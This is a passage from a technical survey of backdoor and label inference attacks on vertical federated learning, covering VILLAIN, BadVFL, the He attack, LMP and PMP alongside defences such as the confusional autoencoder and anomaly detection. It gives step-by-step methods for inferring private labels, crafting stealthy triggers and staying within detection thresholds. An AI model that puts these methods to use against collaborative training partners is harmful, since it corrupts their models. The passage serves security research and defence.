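For larger batches the equations have many solutions, but most would violate the known form of a softmax gradient, which has exactly one negative entry and sums to zero. To find a plausible solution, the attacker in Liu and colleagues' method starts with random guesses for the labels and the other party's embeddings, calculates the average gradient they would produce, and adjusts the guesses until it matches the real one. On CIFAR-10 this recovered 97.7% of the labels with batches of 128 and 89.3% with batches of 2,048, without using any labelled samples.

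Once the attacker knows a triggered sample's label, it can plant a backdoor by forging the gradient for the target class, as in the unencrypted system. Encryption does not prevent this, because the forgery only adds and subtracts 1, which the attacker can do to encrypted numbers. Liu and colleagues call this label replacement.

The paper that proposed hiding the labels also describes a backdoor attack that does not need label inference, because gradient replacement also works on encrypted messages and has the same effect. The attacker had ten known target-class samples to borrow gradients from, and the amplification factor was again set to 10. The backdoor succeeded on more than 90% of triggered samples in some settings.

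### Disguising the labels

Liu and colleagues' defence is the confusional autoencoder. The active party trains on false labels and translates the model's predictions back afterwards. It starts by building two small neural networks: an encoder, which turns a true label $y$ into a disguised one $\tilde{y}$, and a decoder, which turns $\tilde{y}$ back into a restored label $\bar{y}$. It trains them on randomly generated labels, before the joint training and without any customer data, to minimise

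$$L = \text{CE}(y, \bar{y}) - \lambda_1\, \text{CE}(y, \tilde{y}) - \lambda_2\, \text{Entropy}(\tilde{y})$$

CE is the cross-entropy, so the first term makes the decoder restore the true label, and the second pushes the disguised label away from the true one. The entropy term rewards disguised labels that spread their probability over several classes. Without it, the encoder could swap "cat" and "dog", and an attacker who learned the true label of one cat could infer the labels of all the others.

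Suppose the insurer's classes are 1 for high, 2 for medium and 3 for low risk. An encoder might produce these soft labels:

| True class | Disguised label |
|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | (0.04, 0.48, 0.48) |
| 2 (medium risk) | (0.48, 0.04, 0.48) |
| 3 (low risk) | (0.48, 0.48, 0.04) |

During joint training, the insurer computes the loss against the disguised label, so the gradient becomes $S_i - \tilde{y}_i$. If the model currently gives one low-risk applicant the probabilities (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), the wearable firm receives (−0.28, 0.02, 0.26), and the sign rule points to class 1. If another low-risk applicant has (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), the gradient is (0.02, −0.28, 0.26), and the rule points to class 2. The firm gets the wrong class both times and can't tell that the two applicants are in the same class. Once trained, the model might output (0.47, 0.49, 0.04) for a new low-risk applicant. The decoder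 matches this to the third row and returns "low risk".

The table gives Liu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 for a medium weight on the entropy term ($\lambda_2 = 0.5$), with 40 known labels for model completion. Each cell shows the share of labels the attacker inferred correctly, then main-task accuracy. The last column adds a step that rounds the gradients to a few fixed levels.

| Label inference attack | No defence | Autoencoder | Autoencoder and rounding |
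|---|---|---|---|
| Sign rule | 100% / 83.1% | 0.1% / 81.8% | 0.0% / 81.0% |
| Batch average | 89.3% / 81.5% | 26.3% / 80.6% | 6.0% / 74.3% |
| Model completion | 69.8% / 81.1% | 66.1% / 80.1% | 31.7% / 79.3% |
| Completion with malicious optimiser | 74.1% / 80.8% | 72.2% / 80.1% | 64.0% / 77.5% |

The autoencoder defeats attackers who assume the gradients reflect the true labels, and it reduces accuracy only slightly. It barely affects model completion, because an attacker with a few true labels can learn how its bottom model's output relates to them even when the labels are disguised in training. The 0.1% in the first row also overstates the protection. Random guessing among ten classes would be right 10% of the time, so the sign rule is now reliably wrong, and an attacker who suspects a disguise can eliminate the class that the rule picks.

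Liu and colleagues report the backdoor results only in plots. The autoencoder reduced label replacement to about the same level as noise did, and main-task accuracy remained high. The protection depended on the entropy term and increased with entropy. When the encoder only swapped classes, the backdoor still succeeded.

### The VFLAIR benchmark

Zou, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *VFLAIR*, tested eleven attacks and eight defences with common software on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and NUS-WIDE. Six of the attacks infer labels, and label replacement is the only targeted backdoor. Most tests used one passive party and a fixed top model. Without a defence, the label inference attacks based on the sign rule, gradient direction and batch average all scored above 0.97 out of 1. A trainable top model made the system less vulnerable, most clearly to attacks that use the gradients. On MNIST, inference from batch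 averages became much weaker when the parties exchanged messages only once every five updates.

To compare defences, Zou and colleagues combine the attack's success $A$, from 0 to 1, and the change in main-task accuracy $\Delta$ into a single score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{0.5\,A^2 + 0.5\,\Delta^2}}$$

A perfect defence scores 1. If an attack always works, a defence that preserves accuracy but does nothing to stop the attack scores 0.5858. The autoencoder got exactly this score at every setting against the direction attack on a two-class MNIST task. With two classes, the autoencoder has only one wrong class it can use to disguise the true label, and the attacker in this test can use the gradient of one known positive sample to tell the classes apart. This is a serious gap because tasks such as predicting defaults or purchases have two classes.

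The table below gives the scores against label replacement. The first row, a penalty at its weakest setting, stands in for no defence. The last row is mutual information regularisation, which limits how much information the embeddings contain about the label.

| Defence | MNIST | NUS-WIDE | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Sparsification (99.5% dropped) | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
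| Confusional autoencoder ($\lambda_2 = 1$) | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Gaussian noise (strength 0.1) | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Mutual information regularisation ($\lambda = 100$) | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.89 |

The high scores for CIFAR-10 reflect a weak attack rather than effective defences. By the formula, a score of 0.92 with almost no defence implies a backdoor success rate of roughly 13% at most, close to the 10% expected by chance. A defence could only lose points by lowering accuracy. On the other two datasets, the autoencoder helped, but less than noise or mutual information regularisation. Zou and Liu had helped to develop both the autoencoder and the regularisation method, so the autoencoder's low ranking is unlikely to reflect bias against it.

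### Attackers who already know some labels

The entropy term, which makes disguised labels harder to read, also weakened label replacement, even though every low-risk customer still gets the same disguised label and the decoder always translates it back in the same way. Liu and colleagues explain only why an encoder that exchanges classes does not weaken the attack: it treats triggered and ordinary samples alike, so the decoder undoes the exchange for both. The entropy term may help because label replacement multiplies a borrowed gradient by ten without adjusting it to the current prediction. With ordinary labels, this does the attack little harm, because every correction towards the target class raises the target's probability and lowers the others. With the soft label (0.48, 0.48, 0.04), the right correction depends on the current prediction. A borrowed gradient that raises the first entry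 can, once multiplied by ten, push it far beyond 0.48, and the result may no longer decode to "low risk".

An attacker can avoid this difficulty by leaving the gradients alone. Suppose the wearable firm knows a few low-risk customers and puts its trigger only on them. The insurer trains the model to output (0.48, 0.48, 0.04) for these customers, as it does for all low-risk customers, and the model can learn to produce that output whenever the trigger is present. When the firm later adds the trigger to a high-risk applicant's data, the insurer's decoder turns the output into "low risk". The firm doesn't need to know that the labels are disguised. Liu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not designed the autoencoder for attackers with prior knowledge of labels, and researchers tested it against such attackers in 2025 and 2026.

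## 2023–2025: Triggers placed in the embeddings

An attacker who knows or can infer some target-class samples still has to decide where to put the trigger. In the 2020 experiments, the trigger was part of the data, and the attacker's bottom model carried its effect into the embedding. From 2023, in several attacks, the trigger was written directly into the embedding. The wearable firm controls the embedding it sends, so it can choose numbers that no real activity record would produce.

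Placing the trigger in the embedding moves the backdoor from the attacker's bottom model to the top model. Gradient replacement trained the bottom model to make triggered inputs look like the target class. An embedding trigger bypasses the bottom model, so the top model has to learn to associate the trigger with the target class. These attacks therefore need a trainable top model, which was a defence in 2020.

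An embedding trigger can also stay the same throughout training, whereas the embedding of a triggered image changes whenever the bottom model does. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the bottom model also weakens data triggers. The disadvantage for the attacker is that the insurer receives the embedding trigger's values directly.

### How VILLAIN finds target-class samples

*Villain* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) described the VILLAIN attack, which starts from one known training sample of the target class. The attacker first uses this sample to find others of that class, through a procedure called embedding swapping, and only then plants the backdoor.

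Suppose the wearable firm knows one low-risk customer and wants to find more. When person $i$, whose class it does not know, appears in a batch, the firm sends the genuine embedding and notes the length of the gradient $g_i$ that comes back. The next time $i$ appears, the firm sends the known customer's embedding instead and notes the length of the new gradient, $\hat{g}_i$. It counts $i$ as low risk if

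$$\frac{\lVert \hat{g}_i \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert} \leq \theta \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert g_i \rVert \leq \mu$$

where $\theta$ and $\mu$ are thresholds that the attacker sets. If $i$ really is low risk, another low-risk person's embedding still fits the label, and the gradient stays short. If $i$ is high risk, the borrowed embedding pushes the prediction away from the label, the loss rises, and the gradient grows. With $\theta = 2$, a gradient that goes from 0.10 to 0.12 passes the test and one that goes from 0.10 to 0.60 fails. The condition on $\mu$ excludes people whose gradient was long to begin with, for whom the ratio could be small whatever their class.

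Bai and colleagues argue that the gradient's length carries information about the label but its direction does not. That is doubtful for two-class tasks, where Li and colleagues had found direction even more revealing than length, so an attacker on such a task may not need to swap anything.

Each swap gives the top model a false embedding, so the attacker tries to make few swaps. A small classifier, adapted from Fu and colleagues' model completion, ranks the samples in each batch, and the attacker tests only the most promising ones, which on CIFAR-10 means 14 out of 128. The attacker then uses the results to improve the classifier. It makes no swaps in the first few passes through the data, when training is unstable. Later it swaps in embeddings chosen at random from samples it has already assigned to the target class, so that the same vector does not keep appearing under different people's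 identifiers.

On six datasets, between 90% and 96% of the samples that this procedure assigned to the target class belonged to it. On CIFAR-10, the share was 96.08%, compared with 68.12% for model completion and 76.35% for model completion with the malicious optimiser.

### Adding a small pattern

VILLAIN leaves the genuine embedding in place and adds a pattern to it:

$$\tilde{h}_{i,a} = h_{i,a} + E, \qquad E = M \odot (\beta\,\Delta), \qquad \Delta = (+\delta, +\delta, -\delta, -\delta, +\delta, +\delta, \dots)$$

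The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The mask $M$ is 1 in the $m$ positions where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. The attacker picks the positions whose values vary most from sample to sample, because a small change is harder to notice there. The number $\delta$ is the average standard deviation in those positions, and $\beta$ sets the trigger's strength. The trigger therefore scales with the embeddings, and at the default $\beta = 0.4$ it moves each affected value up or down by 40% of $\delta$.

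For example, if the embedding is (2.1, 0.8, 1.5, 1.9, 0.3, 0.6), the first four positions vary most and $\delta$ is 1, then the trigger is (0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4, 0, 0). The firm adds this to the embedding and sends (2.5, 1.2, 1.1, 1.5, 0.3, 0.6), in which no number looks unusual.

The top model can nevertheless detect the pattern, because it sees all the positions together. Suppose it computes a score by adding the numbers in the "plus" positions, subtracting those in the "minus" positions and dividing by $\sqrt{m}$. The trigger raises this score by $\beta\delta\sqrt{m}$. If the numbers vary independently, the score's natural standard deviation is about $\delta$, so the trigger shifts it by $\beta\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations. That is 0.8 for a trigger in four positions, 1.6 for sixteen and 3.2 for all 64 positions of the embeddings in the experiments. Real embeddings are less regular, but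 the estimate fits Bai and colleagues' finding that triggers of at least sixteen positions worked well on every dataset.

Two further steps keep the top model from learning the training triggers too exactly. For each poisoned sample, the attacker switches off some randomly chosen positions of the mask and multiplies the trigger by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.2. The top model therefore has to respond to incomplete patterns of varying strength. At prediction time, the attacker sends the full pattern without randomness. This helped large triggers, but small ones have few positions to lose.

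The attacker also raises its bottom model's learning rate during the normal part of training and lowers it again for the attack. This serves the same purpose as Fu and colleagues' malicious optimiser. Raising the rate may not help if the active party already prescribes a high one.

### VILLAIN's results

The experiments used four image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and ImageNette, which has larger photographs) and two financial tables (Bank Marketing and Give-Me-Some-Credit). Two parties each held half of the features, the top model had three layers, and the attacker poisoned 1% of the embeddings it sent. For comparison, Bai and colleagues ran the same label inference with a replacement trigger, which overwrites part of the embedding with the fixed pattern (1, −1, 1, −1, 1).

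| Dataset | ASR, VILLAIN | ASR, fixed replacement pattern |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.00% | 96.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.68% | 23.66% |
| CINIC-10 | 99.55% | 64.56% |
| ImageNette | 92.79% | 32.39% |
| Bank Marketing | 97.84% | 59.43% |
| Give-Me-Some-Credit | 100.00% | 92.27% |

In a separate test, main-task accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and changed little or rose on the other datasets. The backdoor stabilised after two to nine passes through the data. It still worked when the attacker poisoned only 0.5% of its embeddings, and varying the top model from three to seven layers made little difference. How the active party combined the embeddings mattered more on some datasets. On Bank Marketing, averaging them instead of concatenating cut the ASR to 70.68%.

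These rates probably exclude samples that already belong to the target class. If such samples counted, a trigger with no effect would score about 50% on Bank Marketing when averaged over its two target classes, but one of the weaker baselines scored 9.15%.

The table does not show that adding is better than replacing, because the replacement pattern was only five numbers long, did not scale with the embeddings and lacked the randomisation. The experiments also don't show that the trigger has to be in the embedding. When Bai and colleagues put it in the data instead, a small trigger succeeded on more than 98% of samples on five of the six datasets. On the sixth, ImageNette, the smallest trigger tested succeeded on 41.69% and the largest on 98.66%.

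Bai and colleagues believed they were the first to attempt a backdoor in vertical split learning, and they did not compare VILLAIN with gradient replacement. Their 2023 figures come from their own test system. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested VILLAIN under common settings and measured an ASR of 9.99% on CIFAR-10.

### VILLAIN against defences

Some of the defences Bai and colleagues tried were meant to stop the label inference. Noise calibrated by differential privacy reduced the share of correct inferences on CIFAR-10 to 68.41% at one setting and 20.94% at a stricter one, but it also reduced main-task accuracy to 53.79% and 26.47%. Keeping only the largest half of the gradient's entries left 86.72% of the inferences correct and lowered main-task accuracy by about eleven points. The attack compares the lengths of gradients, and most of a gradient's length comes from its large entries.

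The other defences targeted the backdoor. Pruning, which removes parts of the top model to try to remove the backdoor, reduced the ASR only when it also damaged the model. Anti-backdoor learning looks for poisoned samples among those whose loss falls unusually low during training, but its detection accuracy never exceeded 7.22%. A method that tries to reconstruct the trigger from the top model did not detect the backdoor.

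Bai and colleagues also designed a defence against their own trigger, in which the active party replaces each number in an embedding with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped from 76.08% to 68.22%, but the ASR was still 95.93%. The trigger's shape may be part of the reason. Where its pattern of two pluses and two minuses covers neighbouring positions, the averaging shrinks it to a fifth of its size but does not cancel it. For instance, the second plus has a plus on its left and a minus on its right, which gives 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.2.

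Nearly all of these methods came from ordinary training or horizontal federated learning. None compares the attacker's embedding with the other party's, although the active party has both. Bai and colleagues suggested that the active party could compare what a participant sends now with what it sent earlier. Embedding swapping looks vulnerable to this check, since a person's embedding would change to another person's in one pass and back in the next.

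### The He attack: replacing the whole embedding

He, Shen and colleagues (2024) took a simpler approach in *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning*, which first appeared online in October 2023. Their attacker sends a trigger vector in place of the genuine embedding. Later papers call the attack BackSplitVFL, Optimal Trigger or the SplitNN attack.

The setting has an active party with labels but too few features and a malicious passive party that supplies the rest. During training, the attacker replaces the embeddings of a very small number of target-class samples with the trigger vector. At prediction time, it sends the same vector for anyone it wants in the target class, and the top model should predict that class regardless of the active party's features. The table uses made-up embeddings for two applicants to compare this with VILLAIN.

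| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine embedding | (2.1, 0.8, 1.5, 1.9, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.5, 1.7, 2.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.5) |
| VILLAIN adds (0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4, 0, 0) | (2.5, 1.2, 1.1, 1.5, 0.3, 0.6) | (0.9, 2.1, 1.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5) |
| The He attack substitutes its trigger | (3.0, 0.6, 2.8, 0.4, 1.2, 0.2) | (3.0, 0.6, 2.8, 0.4, 1.2, 0.2) |

VILLAIN's pattern has no connection to the target class until the top model learns one, whereas the He attack starts from a vector that already resembles the class. According to *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026), the attacker uses the mean-shift algorithm to find the density centre of similar embeddings, then applies a scaling factor to increase the vector's influence.

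In its basic form, mean shift starts at one of the embeddings and repeatedly moves to the average of all embeddings within a chosen distance $r$:

$$c \leftarrow \text{average of all } h_{i,a} \text{ with } \lVert h_{i,a} - c \rVert \leq r$$

Mean shift stops when $c$ no longer moves, at a point where the embeddings are dense. For example, if the embeddings were the single numbers 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0, their ordinary average would be 1.72, which is close to none of them. Mean shift with $r = 0.5$, starting from 1.0, would move to 1.15 and stay there, because 4.0 is too far away to be included in the average. The attacker therefore gets a typical target-class embedding even if some of its examples are unusual.

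Scaling matters because the active party's features may point to a different class. Suppose the top model adds up evidence, and a positive total means "low risk". If the dense centre contributes +2 and the insurer's own features contribute −3, the total is −1 and the attack fails. Doubling the vector raises its contribution to +4 and the total to +1. A deeper top model does not just sum the contributions, but a longer vector generally still has more influence.

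The attacker cannot scale without limit, because an enormous vector would be easy to spot. According to Zhao and colleagues, the attack keeps the poisoned embeddings within the largest values found in clean ones, both for each position and for the vector as a whole:

$$|\tilde{h}_j| \leq \max_i |h_{i,j}| \quad \text{for each position } j, \qquad \lVert \tilde{h} \rVert \leq \max_i \lVert h_i \rVert$$

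Here $h_i$ is the attacker's clean embedding for sample $i$. The limit is loose because one extreme sample among thousands sets it. Zhao and colleagues found that the poisoned embeddings were still highly anomalous and that the active party could easily detect them with a threshold at the 99% quantile, the value that 99% of clean embeddings stay below.

He and colleagues had reported that the attack resisted various anomaly detection methods. On four datasets, it achieved success rates of up to 94% with a negligible effect on the model's accuracy. The two accounts of its stealth could both be right, because a detector that looks for values outside the clean range would miss a vector just inside it.

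It is less clear how much the poisoned training contributes. A scaled-up vector from the middle of the target class may be enough to make a top model trained without poisoning predict that class. In 2026, Liu, Lou and colleagues used the same idea in an attack that changes embeddings only at prediction time.

### LMP and PMP

In November 2025, Liu, Lyu, Ren and Cui published two more attacks that write triggers into the embedding, LMP and PMP, in *Targeted Poisoning Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning via Embedding Manipulation*. Zhao and colleagues classify both as adapting the trigger to the target class, like the He attack but unlike VILLAIN.

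Both attacks assume that the attacker can identify training samples of the target class, and LMP requires several. Neither uses a step like embedding swapping to infer more labels, so how well they work depends on what the attacker knows at the start. They also don't constrain the poisoned embeddings to stay close to clean ones. Only the He attack and VILLAIN, of the nine attacks Zhao and colleagues compare, have any such constraint.

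The original experiments with LMP and PMP used a top model with a single layer. This favours an embedding trigger because a single layer adds up the parties' contributions, as in the example above, and an attacker can outweigh the others by making its own contribution large enough. But LMP did not depend entirely on that setting. In the 2026 retest on CIFAR-10, it had the highest ASR of the nine attacks, at 92.04%, while PMP reached 49.59%.

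Zhao and colleagues also took one of the defences in their benchmark, adding noise to the gradients, from this paper. Noise can make label inference harder, but it is poorly suited to defending against LMP and PMP, in which the attackers already have labelled samples and do not infer labels. The active party still trains its top model on the poisoned embeddings.

### Adding compared with replacing

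VILLAIN needs one labelled sample, whereas the He attack and LMP need several. This difference comes mostly from label inference rather than the trigger. An attacker could find samples by embedding swapping and then replace their embeddings, or add VILLAIN's pattern to samples it already knows. But the He attack also needs several samples because it cannot locate a dense region from one point.

Researchers disagree about how hard it is to get these labels. Liu, Lou and colleagues consider a small labelled set realistic because the parties share the training objective and typically exchange a few examples before they start. Zhao and colleagues reject that assumption. A contract between an insurer and its data suppliers could allow or forbid sharing labelled examples, and is one of the cheaper precautions available.

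The two operations also give the top model different evidence. In training, the trigger appears almost only on target-class samples, so the honest party's embedding nearly always points to the same class as the trigger. The top model is therefore trained on very few samples in which the two conflict, although the attack depends on such cases. An additive trigger also leaves the attacker's genuine features in place. When the wearable firm adds the pattern to a high-risk applicant's embedding, the pattern has to outweigh the firm's own evidence of high risk as well as the clinic's. If the firm replaces the embedding instead, only the clinic's evidence remains.

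However, replacing an embedding leaves a more obvious trace than adding a trigger to it. Unless the attacker varies the replacement vector, the active party receives identical embeddings for different people, which almost never happens by chance with long vectors of decimals. Zhao and colleagues write that He and colleagues took repeated patterns into account as one of the signs of poisoning. An additive trigger produces a different vector for each person and keeps most numbers within their usual range.

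The poisoning can still be detected. If a dataset has ten classes of equal size and the attacker poisons 1% of all embeddings, it has to mark about 10% of the samples in the target class and almost none elsewhere. The active party has the labels and can examine the embeddings class by class. Displaced embeddings should be much easier to find when they make up 10% of a class than when they make up 1% of the whole dataset. Zhao and colleagues note that VILLAIN's additions can still produce embeddings that do not fit the normal distribution.

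Both kinds of trigger can affect the top model only through the attacker's share of its input. Bai and colleagues divided the features equally among more parties, one of which was the attacker. Their last dataset consisted of artificial records modelled on the two financial datasets. The table cells give VILLAIN's attack success rate (ASR).

| Dataset | 2 parties | 4 parties | 8 parties | 16 parties |
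|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.00% | 100.00% | 94.86% | 87.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.68% | 98.57% | 65.59% | 23.57% |
| CINIC-10 | 99.55% | 84.98% | 59.12% | 37.32% |
| ImageNette | 92.79% | 80.64% | 62.19% | 36.89% |
| Simulated records | 98.14% | 95.14% | 88.53% | 69.17% |

Bai and colleagues attribute the drop to the attacker's smaller share of the input, but poorer label inference probably contributes too. On CIFAR-10, the share of correct inferences fell from 96.08% with two parties to 65.39% with sixteen, so with sixteen parties about a third of the samples that the attacker believed to be in the target class belonged to other classes. Adding the trigger to those samples trains the top model to associate it with those other classes.

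An attack that starts from known samples avoids this problem, and replacement seems to work better when the attacker holds a small share of the input. Zhao and colleagues ran all four attacks on satellite images whose features were split across sixteen parties, so the attacker held one sixteenth of the input. The ASR was 100% for the He attack, 69.35% for LMP, 29.84% for PMP and 15.10% for VILLAIN.

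## 2023–2025: Triggers placed in the input data

An attacker can also put the trigger in its raw data, for instance by changing a few values in a person's activity record. This is harder, because the trigger must pass through the bottom model before it can affect the top model.

Write $\delta$ for the change to the attacker's features. If it is small, the embedding becomes approximately

$$G_a(x_{i,a} + \delta;\, \theta_a) \approx h_{i,a} + J_i\,\delta, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial G_a(x_{i,a};\, \theta_a)}{\partial x_{i,a}}$$

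The matrix $J_i$ describes how much each number in the embedding changes when each feature changes. It differs from person to person and changes whenever the attacker updates its bottom model. The same $\delta$ therefore shifts different people's embeddings by different amounts and in different directions, so there is no fixed pattern for the top model to learn. If the trained bottom model barely uses a feature, the matching entries of $J_i$ are close to zero and a trigger placed there has almost no effect.

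Zhao and colleagues suggest that this weakening may explain why, on satellite images, triggers written into the embedding beat input triggers whether the attacker supplied half of the top model's input or a sixteenth. But on two tabular datasets in the same benchmark, some input triggers came close to the best embedding trigger, and Bai and colleagues had good results with small input triggers on five of their six datasets. One likely reason is that training can also strengthen an input trigger. If the trigger regularly accompanies the target class, the active party's honest gradients train the attacker's bottom model to pass it on.

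Input triggers may also benefit the attacker. If the trigger is the same for everyone, someone without control of the wearable firm's computers could activate it by producing the right pattern of movement.

### BadVFL (Naseri): finding the classes partway through training

Partway through training, the attacker in *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) runs a procedure similar to Fu and colleagues' model completion, then uses the remaining rounds for poisoning. The attacker has a few labelled examples, 40 for CIFAR-10, and runs them through its partly trained bottom model. It trains a small classifier on the resulting embeddings and uses it to estimate the labels of its training samples.

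The attack's success depends heavily on when the attacker switches to poisoning. In a 100-round run on CIFAR-10, switching after 10 rounds gave an ASR of 35%, because the attacker's label estimates were still poor. The ASR rose to 85% with a switch after 60 rounds, but fell to 37% with a switch after 90, because too little training remained for the top model to learn the trigger. Naseri and colleagues switched when main-task accuracy had reached about 70% of its final value. A passive party cannot observe that accuracy or know its final value in advance, and they left open how an attacker would choose the moment in practice.

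The backdoor makes the model classify inputs from one class, the source, as another, the target. The attacker can pick the two classes at random or look for a pair that is easy to confuse. To find such a pair, it measures the average distance between the embeddings of every two classes and takes the closest pair. On CIFAR-10, this selected dogs as the source and cats as the target.

Next, the attacker decides where in each image to put the trigger. It uses gradients for this, but they come from its own small classifier and not from the active party. For every pixel $p$ of a source image, it computes how strongly the classifier's loss $\hat{\ell}_i$ responds to a change in that pixel. The result is called a saliency map. The attacker then slides a window $w$ of 3 by 3 or 5 by 5 pixels over its part of the image and places the trigger where the average response is largest:

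$$w_i^* = \arg\max_{w}\; \frac{1}{|w|} \sum_{p \in w} \left| \frac{\partial \hat{\ell}_i}{\partial x_{i,p}} \right|$$

Choosing trigger positions with a saliency map counters the weakening of the trigger in the bottom model, because it avoids areas where a change would barely move the embedding. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) was 85% with the saliency map and 62% with randomly chosen positions, while main-task accuracy differed by only one percentage point.

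The last step brings the two classes together in the embedding space. With $x^s$ for a dog image, $x^t$ for a cat image and $\delta$ for the trigger, the attacker minimises

$$\sum_i \left\lVert G_a(x_i^{s} + \delta) - G_a(x_i^{t}) \right\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \leq \epsilon$$

The attacker makes copies of its dog images and adds the trigger to them. It then replaces some of its cat images with altered versions whose embeddings lie close to those of the triggered dogs. The active party still labels these samples as cats, so the top model learns that this region of the embedding space means "cat". A triggered dog later falls into the same region. (The paper is not consistent about what the attacker adjusts. Its formula optimises the bottom model, while the text describes learning changes to the images. Both reduce the distance.)

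The other party's half of the picture limits what a trigger in the attacker's half can achieve. For example, the other half might show a cat during training but a dog when the attacker uses the backdoor. Choosing similar classes reduces this conflict.

### What the Naseri experiments found

Naseri and colleagues used the image datasets CIFAR-10, CINIC-10 and CIFAR-100 and the Criteo advertising data, although the paper's abstract mentions only three datasets. In the main tests, two passive parties each held half of the features, and the active party had only the labels. For Criteo, the attacker set half of its numerical features to a fixed value outside their normal range.

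Each cell below gives the ASR, then main-task accuracy.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | 1% budget, random classes | 10% budget, random classes | 10% budget, closest classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81% | 61% / 81% | 85% / 77% | 89% / 76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74% | 47% / 73% | 78% / 70% | 81% / 67% |
| CINIC-10 | 73% | 55% / 73% | 74% / 69% | 77% / 67% |
| Criteo | 71% | 58% / 74% | 79% / 67% | only two classes |

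In the paper's description of the procedure, the budget is a share of the target class. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a 10% budget is 500 images, or 1% of the training set. On CIFAR-100, main-task accuracy fell by four points at a 10% budget and by fourteen points at 50%, which is surprising because the source and target classes together make up only 2% of the images. Either the poisoning harmed the attacker's bottom model for all classes, or the experiments counted the budget differently.

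The success rates may also overstate the trigger's effect, because the model would mistake some dogs for cats without it, and choosing the closest classes makes such mistakes more common. The randomly chosen pairs (aeroplanes and cars, buses and trains, ships and lorries) were not very different either. Zhao and colleagues average the ASR over all true classes, which is a harder test for an attack that prepares only one source class.

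They also list this attack among those that need knowledge of the full label space, but Naseri and colleagues' own tests suggest that the attacker only has to recognise the source and target classes. When the attacker had labelled examples for only four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, its classifier labelled just 34% of the training samples correctly, but the ASR was still 84%.

Naseri and colleagues also tested the attack on CIFAR-100 with eight parties, one of them an attacker. The attack success rate (ASR) was 74%, and main-task accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. For these tests they had doubled the budget to 20% and used the closest classes, so the ASR does not rule out an effect from adding parties.

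### Countermeasures against the Naseri attack

Naseri and colleagues tested Isolation Forest as a way to find poisoned embeddings within each class. The algorithm repeatedly splits data at random values and gives high anomaly scores to unusual points, which are usually isolated after few splits. For each participant and class, the active party removed the most unusual embeddings from the top model's training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell from 85% to 34%, while main-task accuracy fell from 77% to 75%.

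In the test, the active party knew the attacker's poisoning budget, which it would not normally know, and used it to set the number of embeddings to remove. If it had to guess, it would leave poisoned samples in the training set by guessing too low or discard genuine ones by guessing too high. Naseri and colleagues also warn that the computation required grows quickly with the number of samples.

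Adding random noise to the embeddings before they reach the top model lowered the attack success rate from 85% to 58% at a variance of 0.1, and to 42% at a variance of 1. Main-task accuracy barely changed. This is a much better trade-off than earlier experiments found when adding noise to the gradients, but the result comes from one dataset and one attack, and the backdoor still worked on many samples.

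Naseri and colleagues rejected Neural Cleanse, an established method for finding and removing backdoors in ordinary neural networks. Neural Cleanse looks for trigger signals in the model's input, but in VFL the active party could apply it only to the embeddings. The researchers expect a pattern from the raw image to be much harder to detect there.

### BadVFL (Xuan): one known sample and the direction of gradients

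Xuan and colleagues gave their 2023 attack the same name, but it needs only one known training sample of the target class. To find more, the attacker takes five random samples from each batch and replaces its own features for them with those of the known sample. It then compares the direction of the gradients it receives with that of the known sample's gradient:

$$\cos(g_t, g_j) = \frac{g_t \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_t \rVert\, \lVert g_j \rVert}$$

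Here $g_t$ is the gradient for the known sample and $g_j$ is the gradient for the sample under test. The attacker treats $j$ as a member of the target class if the result exceeds 0.6.

The replacement removes differences caused by the attacker's features, so only the other party's features and the label can make the gradients differ. Suppose the top model adds the embeddings, and the known customer belongs to class 3. If the model gives that customer the probabilities (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), the gradient is (0.2, 0.3, −0.5). Suppose the model gives another person (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) after the replacement. If this person is also in class 3, their gradient is (0.3, 0.3, −0.6), and its similarity to the known customer's gradient is 0.99. If the person is in class 1, the gradient is (−0.7, 0.3, 0.4) and the similarity is −0.47.

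A top model with one trainable layer multiplies all these vectors by the same matrix, which usually leaves gradients from the same class close together. With more layers, the transformation varies from sample to sample. This fits Xuan and colleagues' finding that adding hidden layers weakened the attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which they attributed to misidentified samples. The added layers made little difference on the breast tissue images and film reviews.

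Bai and colleagues, whose VILLAIN attack compares gradient lengths after a similar swap, had argued that gradient direction carries no information about the label. Xuan and colleagues' results contradict this, at least for a top model with a single layer, because most of the samples they identified belonged to the target class. The errors on CIFAR-10 were mainly between similar classes, such as cats and dogs.

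### Why weaker ordinary features make the trigger stronger

Once the attacker has found target-class samples, Xuan and colleagues replace the attacker's features for each one with those of a random sample from the same batch, then add the trigger. Without this replacement, the model could classify the samples from their ordinary features and would be less likely to learn the trigger.

A simple two-class model shows the effect. Let the score for "low risk" be

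$$z = u + v + w\tau, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

where $u$ is the clinic's evidence, $v$ is the evidence from the wearable firm's ordinary features, and $\tau$ is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The weight $w$ measures how much the model relies on the trigger, and $p$ is the predicted probability of low risk. For a person whose label is "low risk", one training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight by

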